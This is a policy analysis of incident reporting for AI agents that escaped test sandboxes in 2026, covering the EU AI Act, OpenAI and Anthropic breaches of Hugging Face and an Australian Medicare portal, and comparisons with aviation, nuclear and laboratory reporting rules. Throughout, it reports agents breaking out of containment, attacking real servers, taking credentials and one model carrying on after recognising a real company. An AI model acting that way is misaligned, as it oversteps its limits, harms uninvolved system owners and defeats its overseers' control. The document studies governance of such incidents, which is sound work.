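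OpenAI met that deadline comfortably. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission within about a day of discovering the link. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July and disclosed them publicly on 30 July, so it may have met the five-day deadline or missed it by a few hours.

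The code is also the only part of the EU's rules that mentions near misses. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a firm that sells compliance training, Hennis (2026) found mentions in three of the code's measures and none in the Act. A developer must consider near misses when it identifies risks, reassesses its safety framework and updates its report on a model. So if Birch had read the log and told Alder about the agent that noted a way through the mirror on 3 March, Alder would have to consider the incident in that work. It wouldn't have to file an incident report about the note.

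### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta call it unclear and say the Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover the breach. For this they cite *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. But the article's summary describes the breach as "reportable under the EU AI Act" and adds that future incidents may not be. The article therefore supports the broader worry that the Act will miss some cases, but it is an odd source for the view that OpenAI had nothing to report.

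The disagreement matters less for OpenAI than for other companies. OpenAI signed the code, so it would have found it awkward to argue that a cyberattack on Hugging Face wasn't serious. Meta didn't sign, and could more easily rely on the definition alone. A company's legal duty to report may therefore depend partly on whether it signed a voluntary code.

OpenAI has been more selective about disclosing its other incidents. In May its agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages similar to PyPI. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident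 de sécurité*. Euractiv says the EU's rules require the report, but notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

According to Euractiv, OpenAI also didn't report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. Hennis claims that the company did report it. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because it followed the matter with the Commission and clearly distinguished the Hugging Face report from the two other incidents.

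Euractiv infers from this pattern that OpenAI may read the duty narrowly and report only the worst case. That reading of Article 3(49) would be defensible, but each incident looks minor by itself, and if the AI Office hears about only one, it can't notice that the same company's agents keep turning up on other people's websites. OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting in mid-September, just before Euractiv's story.

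The Commission's reporting template and the code both state that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason for companies to stay silent, but it gives them much less protection than American pilots get when they report incidents, because the AI Office can still open an investigation after reading the report.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

The definition of a serious incident matters here only if the Act applies to tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that many specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply to the summer's breaches.

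Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, hold a similar view. They warn that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

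The Act partly supports the Commission's position. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will, which can easily happen during training. It would be strange if the Act regulated a model at that stage but did not cover an attack the model carried out. But a court would give more weight to the Act, which contains the exemption for testing, than to the Commission's own guidelines, which are the source of much of what it says about a model's life cycle.

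The exception for real-world testing does not clearly apply to OpenAI's test. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, with the aim of gathering reliable data. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a simulation, and nobody planned to gather data on Hugging Face's servers. One could argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents got out, but this stretches a definition that seems to be written for planned trials.

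About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the agents broke in. If the company was selling that model in the EU by then, it probably could not rely on the exemption for models not yet on the market. The other 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. On the strictest reading of the Act, a company could avoid it entirely by never selling its most dangerous model.

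Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still being tested. He described the Act as product legislation, built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. The Act's strongest remedies reflect this. They let the AI Office restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, but they have no effect on a model that is not for sale.

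Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin made a related point to Soares, that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is now using a different one. He thinks the more important question is how regulators can prevent the next incident, and suggests they spell out what they may require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. This seems the most useful idea in the debate because it would address the sandbox directly. But it depends on the Commission being right that the Act covers testing, which only the EU's courts can finally decide.

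### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and before most of the later disclosures. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). That grace period wouldn't cover GPT-5.6.

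The office can request documents and information under Article 91 and test a model itself under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. A company that ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect or misleading answer, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, as lawyers explain on Mondaq. A developer could therefore be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer about an incident it had no duty to report.

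The first formal requests date from 29 August, according to Mondaq. More than 30 went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, which is unrelated to test breaches. Others went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described three topics: security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

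Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Constantin's outlet couldn't independently confirm this. The requests may be the same ones the office sent in late August, since they cover the same three topics.

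Euronews, like Fischer and Presta, calls this an investigation, which is accurate only loosely. A request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the law, and Hardwareluxx reported no such finding and no sanction. It also wasn't public whether the office had sent ordinary or more formal requests. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, still mentioned no finding or fine.

The requests are still useful. The AI Office can ask a developer such as Alder how it isolates its agents and who checks the isolation, then compare the answers with those of its competitors. If several companies admitted to the same weakness, the office would know what to look for next. But it has only about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei thinks that is far too few. He supports the office's powers and wants the Commission to give it more money, technical staff and political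 backing.

Dogwood has no formal role in this process. The Act lets businesses that build a developer's model into their own products complain to the AI Office, and Mondaq's lawyers think a well-supported complaint could lead to an inquiry. A firm doesn't have that right if its only connection to the model is that the model broke into its server. It could still write to the AI Office, but the office wouldn't have to treat the letter as a formal complaint.

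### Computer-crime law and liability

American computer-crime law doesn't fill the gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. Birch intended to attack a fictional company and reached Dogwood by mistake. Fischer and Presta conclude that no one is clearly responsible when AI systems act by themselves, and that companies mostly aren't responsible for the break-ins.

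That conclusion may be a little too broad, because the case against a tester would be stronger if its staff knew that agents were attacking real servers and deliberately let them continue. Prosecutors would still have to use that knowledge to prove intent. Dogwood could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The Act punishes break-ins but doesn't require anybody to report them, and a company that fears prosecution may well disclose less.

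The EU also has a gap in liability, because it shelved planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm. Benifei and the three other lawmakers want that gap closed. Gori pointed Soares to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. The second test is much better for a case like Dogwood's, because the breach was unintended but someone could have read the log.

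### Pending bills in Congress and Australia's response

Two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were still pending in December 2026, so neither imposed any duty on developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the idea behind a kill switch is that developers must be able to suspend or shut down their models in the face of severe risks. That could shorten an attack if somebody notices it and decides to use the switch. OpenAI could already stop its agents in July, but was slow to do so. Dogwood also wouldn't learn from a shutdown which password to change. For that, Congress would have to require developers to notify the owner of any system that an agent has entered.

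In Australia, the Medicare breach exposed a similar gap. In December 2025 the government had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a separate AI act. Those laws put reporting duties on the organisation that holds the data or runs the infrastructure. The national data breach scheme, for example, covers personal information whose exposure is likely to cause serious harm, but the portal reportedly held only aggregate figures. If the agent had taken patients' records, Services Australia, not OpenAI, would have had to notify people.

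The government investigated the breach, and parliament held the inquiry at which Kwon gave evidence. An inquiry can recommend a reporting duty, but parliament would have to pass a law to create one. A useful law would apply to the company running the agent and set a reporting deadline that runs from when that company discovers the intrusion. If the deadline had been short, OpenAI could not have waited to finish its own investigation before telling Services Australia.

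## AI incident reporting measured against other industries

A developer could follow all ten October practices and still take four weeks to tell an agency like Services Australia about a breach, because the practices set no deadline for telling anyone. Airlines, reactor operators and laboratories have rules that specify what they must report, how soon and to whom. Some of these rules would suit AI testing well, while others depend on conditions it lacks, such as a large number of people filing reports or a regulator that can withdraw a licence.

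### The October practices beside four older systems

The table covers American rules except where it names NIS2, the EU directive. CIRCIA's duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

| | October 2026 practices | Aviation | Nuclear power | Biological laboratories (select agents) | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight | An accident, or an incident on a fixed list | Listed plant events | Exposure, escape past the primary barrier, loss or theft | Substantial attack on the reporting organisation |
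| Clock | None for voluntary notices | Immediately; written report 10 days after an accident | 1, 4 or 8 hours for calls; 60 days for written reports | Immediately on discovery; written form in 7 days | CIRCIA: 72 hours; NIS2: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month |
| Recipient | Affected parties, CAISSI and the NSA | NTSB; NASA for voluntary reports | NRC | CDC or the Agriculture Department | CISA; national authorities under NIS2 |
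| Near misses | Voluntary | Compulsory if listed, otherwise voluntary | Compulsory for many | Compulsory once the agent passes the primary barrier | Voluntary under NIS2 |
| Protection for the reporter | None promised | Conditional waiver of penalties for reports to NASA | Possible reduction in penalty | Anonymous hotline for staff | CIRCIA limits the use of reports against the victim |
| Independent investigation | By auditors the operator chooses | By the NTSB, which can't punish | By the NRC, which can | By the agencies that inspect the laboratory | No standing body since January 2025 |
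| Publication | Where appropriate, as early as feasible | NTSB reports; NASA reports without names | Event notices and most written reports | Mostly annual totals | Listed companies disclose material incidents |

The October trigger depends partly on whether anybody instructed the agent, while the older triggers depend mostly on what happened. A laboratory worker who drops a flask outside the safety cabinet can report it before anyone knows whether it was an accident or sabotage. A better rule would make any entry by an agent into an outside system reportable and let investigators determine whether anybody instructed it.

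Near misses raise a similar problem, because Birch has to judge whether an incident was "reasonably foreseeable". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent. A fixed list of reportable events, like the NTSB's, would help. It could include an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, using a password nobody gave it, or disabling a monitor.

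*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes another trigger for incident reports. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model posed no unacceptable threat to national security, and would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. Ortega designed this for publicly released models but notes that developers could also write such arguments for models they use internally.

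The idea works rather well when adapted to a sandbox. Suppose Birch had claimed in writing that its agents couldn't reach outside machines. The agent's note of 3 March about the mirror would have disproved the claim, so Birch would have had to report it a week before the breach. The weakness, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a company can reduce its reporting by claiming less. He suggests that a government agency review the arguments beforehand. For a sandbox, that review could be short because few claims matter.

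The October practices improve on most of the older rules by having operators contact the people affected. Aviation and laboratory reports go mainly to the authorities. The closest match is a nuclear plant's duty to be able to warn state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. That warning is separate from the call to the NRC because the people near the plant need to act before the investigators do. Dogwood's need for a quick call is similar.

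### When a report on the Medicare breach would have been due

None of the older rules applied to OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. The calculations apply each of them anyway, as if the intrusion had been a reportable event. They use the Australian date of the break-in, 19 June (18 June in the United States), and take 12 August as the date of discovery. OpenAI's notice arrived on 10 September.

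| Borrowed rule | Clock | Report due | Notice of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, first notice | Immediately after the event | 19 June | 83 days late |
| Aviation, written accident report | 10 days after the event | 29 June | 73 days late |
| Nuclear, telephone call | 8 hours after the event | 19 June | 83 days late |
| Nuclear, written report | 60 days after discovery | 11 October | 31 days early |
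| Select agents, first notice | Immediately on discovery | 12 August | 29 days late |
| Select agents, written form | 7 days, counted from discovery | 19 August | 22 days late |
| NIH, significant problem | 30 days, counted from discovery | 11 September | 1 day early |
| NIS2, early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 13 August | 28 days late |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 15 August | 26 days late |
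| October practices | None | No date | Neither early nor late |

The due dates for the same breach run from 19 June to 11 October, a spread of 114 days. OpenAI's email would have been on time under only two of the rules, and neither does much to justify its timing. The nuclear industry allows 60 days for a detailed written report, but that report normally follows a telephone call. The NIH rules on genetic engineering allow 30 days, but they require laboratories to report the more serious exposures immediately.

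The comparison with other industries is weakest for reporting deadlines that run from the event itself. Airlines and reactor operators usually notice an event at once, but nobody at OpenAI noticed the agent entering the Medicare portal. A deadline of 19 June would have penalized OpenAI for poor monitoring, which a separate rule could do more fairly.

The eight-hour nuclear rule also fits badly because, for some hidden faults, it requires a call only if the problem still exists when somebody discovers it. By August the agent had finished with the portal, so OpenAI might have argued that the rule didn't require a call. But Services Australia needed one because the flaw in the portal was still open and OpenAI knew about it.

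The table leaves out the SEC's deadline of four business days because that period starts when a company decides that an incident is material to investors. If OpenAI had been a listed company and had made that decision on 12 August, its filing would have been due on 18 August. Few investors would probably care about statistics on skin medicines, so OpenAI would more likely not have filed at all.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also needs to specify whose discovery counts. In European aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 gives an employee with a duty to report 72 hours from becoming aware of an event, and the organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the authority. The first period starts even if managers don't yet know about the event. Under these rules, if an OpenAI engineer had found the intrusion on 12 August and both the engineer and the company had used all their time,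 the report would have been due on 18 August.

Ortega proposes a limit of 24 hours after discovery, which would have meant 13 August. He accepts that a company may not understand much by then, but a government agency may need to start limiting the damage. A 24-hour limit seems reasonable for the first message to a system's owner, because the sender needs to know only which system its agent entered and roughly when. A report to a government office could wait until the third day without much harm.

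### Who should have the duty to report

Computer security law puts the duty to report an attack on the victim. But when an AI agent leaves a test and attacks another system, the attack comes from a lawful company with a legal department and a detailed record of what its agent did. Under a law like CIRCIA, Services Australia would have had to report the Medicare breach, and the 72-hour deadline could hardly have started until OpenAI chose to write to it.

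Much like a laboratory growing plague bacteria, a developer testing agents decides to do the hazardous work, builds the barriers, and can stop the work if a barrier fails. The developer is also usually the only party that can say what escaped. The duty to report should fall on whoever has that control and knowledge, which for a test breach is the company running the agent.

Ortega compares AI with reactors, aircraft and laboratories for a different reason. He calls these sectors "security-critical" because their worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months, and argues that advanced AI may soon belong with them. Someone who doubts that forecast can reject his comparison, and the test breaches of 2026 lend the doubt some support, since the victims mostly lost passwords, data and staff time. The argument from control doesn't depend on the forecast, and would apply to Dogwood's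 customer list even if no AI system ever killed anybody.

Cybersecurity law also focuses on compromised systems, so it can miss harm caused by an AI model that no one has broken into. A technically secure system can still cause harm through unintended actions, MeriTalk reports from NIST's account of its May workshop. No criminal had broken into OpenAI's model before it entered the Medicare portal, so a developer in OpenAI's position could truthfully have answered no if asked whether anyone had compromised its systems.

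The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Cleared defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. If the bill copied the contractors' definition of an incident, a supplier might have to report a theft of its files but not a break-in by its own AI agent, though one sentence in the definition could prevent that.

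Aviation also shows how a developer and an evaluator could divide the duty to report. An aircraft's operator makes the first report, regardless of who built the aircraft. Birch launched the run that reached Dogwood, so Birch would make the first call to Dogwood and tell Alder at the same time. Alder would have its own duty to report as soon as it learned of the breach. Dogwood might then get two calls about the same break-in, but that is much better than getting no call at all.

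The comparison with reactors and laboratories fails on licensing. The NRC knows of every reactor in the country and can shut one down, and a laboratory must register before holding a select agent. Nobody needs a licence to train or test a frontier model in the United States, so a reporting law would first have to define whom it covers. California uses a computing-power threshold, which covers Alder but not Birch.

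Researchers differ on how much else carries over. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about building on proven frameworks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, is more cautious, citing Vermeer's finding that the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI, but none is a complete template.

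It seems right to model the duty to report test breaches on the rules for laboratories and reactors, but investigators will still need computer security methods, because the agent leaves traces in server logs and stolen passwords. Victims should also keep any reporting duties they already have. When Services Australia lost control of a government server, Australians had an interest in knowing, regardless of who was responsible.

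### Objections to borrowing these rules

NASA can keep a pilot who reports an incident anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But only a few companies train frontier models, and any informed reader could guess who ran a test in which 700 agents attacked a model-sharing platform. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, suggests that standard reports use categories instead of narrative text, with each category broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. The paper acknowledges that such reports would be less detailed.

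With so few developers, reports would have to leave out a lot of useful detail to keep companies anonymous. A category such as "agent reached the internet through supporting software" might hide Alder's identity, but other testers need to know that the software was a package mirror and which setting was wrong. The reply works better if the aim is to protect people rather than hide companies. The same paper points to Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", meaning that people aren't punished for honest mistakes. An engineer at Birch could have that protection even if CAISSI knew that the report concerned Birch.

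Companies also worry about their reputations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make them less hesitant to report incidents. The recipient would keep a company's name from the public for a time, but not from Dogwood, which has to know whom to call back.

#### Reports that help attackers

An incident report may describe a weakness that attackers can still exploit. The computer security industry handles this risk through coordinated disclosure. *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a guide for software suppliers that CISA and four allied agencies published in July 2026. The guide recommends acknowledging a researcher's report within a set time, ideally two or three business days, and keeping such reports out of ordinary customer support channels,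 where staff may overlook them.

A researcher found keys to some cloud systems belonging to CISA, America's cyber defence agency, in a public code repository and sent nine emails that went unanswered. The agency became aware of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. If CISA can miss a warning like that, a duty to notify won't achieve much unless the people receiving notices also have a working channel for them.

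*Beyond Predictable Paths* also proposes varying the level of detail by purpose, so that a public report differs from one meant for reproducing the incident or for a court. In the Dogwood case, Dogwood would get the stolen password and the time of each login, other testers would get the faulty setting, and the public would get a summary. That answers most of the objection, but a trick that gets agents out of many companies' sandboxes and has no quick fix is a harder case. The recipients might have to keep the details among themselves for months.

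Trade secrets are a harder problem because they remain sensitive after a flaw is patched. The paper cites the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. A report on a test breach can usually avoid this problem. Other testers want to know how the agent got out, and the developer can explain that without revealing its training methods.

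#### Causes that nobody understands

Nobody can yet reliably determine from a model's internals why it attacked a server, and a rerun may not reproduce the attack, as ExecutiveGov reports. A critic could reasonably ask what anyone would learn from incident reports that list the cause as unknown.

A first incident report doesn't need to establish the cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that has companies report in steps. A company first says what went wrong and what the likely cause is, then gives definite root causes in the final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that vague open questions may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

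The critic also treats two different kinds of cause as one. Why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company is a hard scientific question. It could reach that company because the test machines had an open internet connection. Most of the practical lessons of 2026 concerned ordinary infrastructure, such as package servers and network rules, and other testers could have applied those lessons without a theory of how models reason.

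Ezell and colleagues note that investigators may need more access to a company's proprietary systems than outsiders normally have. Ortega would give a government agency the power to examine documents and, to some extent, the model's internals. METR and Redwood got access to OpenAI's records by agreement, with limits on the questions they could ask, and another company may offer less access or none.

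#### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

Incident reports can be wrong whether they come early or late. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was wrong, and so was its much later email to Services Australia.

The usual response is to report in stages, which works best if the form shows how certain each statement is. Sidhu and colleagues mention the simple method of marking every date as known, estimated or unknown. They also suggest leaving hard questions, such as how many people an incident harmed, for a later report. With a form like that, OpenAI could have written in August that it had not yet determined whether its model had taken credentials, which would have given Services Australia a reason to change its passwords.

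Some early reports may be deliberately false. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could send fake reports to distract regulators from real incidents, and that agents are getting better at writing convincing fakes. This mainly affects channels open to the public. Companies could report through a known contact with a verified account, while staff check outside tips more carefully. The public channel should stay open because outsiders may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did when it noticed its intrusion before OpenAI.

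#### Fear of being sued

A company that reports a breach gives victims evidence they can use in court. Ezell and colleagues write that organisations are unsure about their liability when they document and share incident information, and that this can discourage full reports. The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis offers the best-developed response in the recent literature, summarised in *Beyond Training*. He wants the EU's AI incident rules to adopt two principles from aviation: reporting should be separate from liability, and independent authorities should investigate incidents.

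Protecting a pilot who reports a mistake is easier to justify than protecting a company that does. Letting a pilot keep her licence after an honest mistake takes nothing from anyone else. If OpenAI could escape all liability by filing a form, the people harmed by its test would have to cover their own losses. A developer might even run riskier tests if it knew that a prompt report would protect it.

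A narrower legal protection would avoid most of this. It would stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself, but they could still prove the same facts from server logs and witnesses. Dogwood could still sue Birch over the stolen list, but Birch would be no worse off for having described the faulty mirror honestly. Reckless conduct should get no protection. Regulation 376/2014 already withholds it from people who commit wilful misconduct or show serious disregard for an obvious risk.

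Lawmakers have so far adopted other industries' reporting duties more readily than the protections that accompany them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew attention to NASA's confidential system and to aviation's limited immunity for people who report. SB 53, which California enacted later that year, exempts incident reports from public records requests but contains no comparable waiver of penalties. A company that can plausibly argue it needn't report an incident has little incentive to report it.

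### Whether reporting prevents accidents

Flying and nuclear power have both become much safer since the 1970s, when their present reporting systems took shape, but many other things changed at the same time. The 1974 crash near Dulles that led to NASA's reporting system also led the FAA to require a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. It is hard to say how much the reports and the device each contributed to any later drop in such crashes.

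The clearest evidence is about changes to rules. Ortega describes how a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 prompted a research programme on fire safety and, in 1980, new NRC rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC placed resident inspectors at every plant and began calculating the probability of different failures. These changes followed serious accidents that nobody could have hidden, so they are better evidence of what a regulator can do with a good investigation than of the value of collecting thousands of minor reports.

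The evidence on whether reporting smaller events prevents accidents is mixed. The NRC knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but that didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for its air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This is strong evidence that protecting people who report increases reporting, but not that it reduces collisions.

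Research on hospitals tests incident reporting more directly, and the results are discouraging. In 2015 Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in health care. They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that patients did better. Hospitals may be harder to improve than aircraft because patients vary more than engines do. Still, the review suggests that setting up an incident database won't necessarily improve safety in other industries as it did in aviation.

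Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about AI, writing that collecting incident information doesn't by itself enable learning or reduce risk. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) finds that existing AI incident databases lack investigators of their own. These databases also cover many unrelated industries, while the NTSB's public records rest on long investigations by specialists. An office that received reports on test breaches would have a narrower subject, which should help, but it would still need investigators.

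A new reporting system would also be hard to judge by its numbers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that raw counts can't distinguish more harmful AI systems from more widely used ones, and recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. For tests, the number of runs is a natural measure of exposure. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If it ran 300,000 similar tests the next year and found nine break-ins, the count would rise by half while the rate fell to 3 per 100,000. Even the fall in the rate would mean little if the new tests had less internet access.

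The number of incidents also depends on how people count them. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as about 700 if each participating agent counts separately. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs. Without a standard unit, two companies with identical safety records could report very different totals.

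Many cases also remain undiscovered. *Deviant Machines* (2026) gives several signs of this. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by replicating the attacker's decoding method. A dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI has said its review of old logs will take months. The number of known incidents will therefore keep rising for a while even if the tests are getting safer.

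The same paper argues for counting contained cases as well as failures. Readers could then distinguish a developer that stops 99 of 100 escape attempts from one that stops one of two, although each has had a single breach. Companies would also have something creditable to report. Automated monitors won't detect all of these cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

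A reporting duty might have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May 2026. If a rule had required a report within three days, someone senior would have had to sign it at the start of June, more than two weeks before the Medicare breach and about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That person might still have let the tests continue, but they would have known about the problem. A reporting duty probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's incidents from recurring between April and July, because nobody had noticed them, and the company needed better monitoring to detect them.
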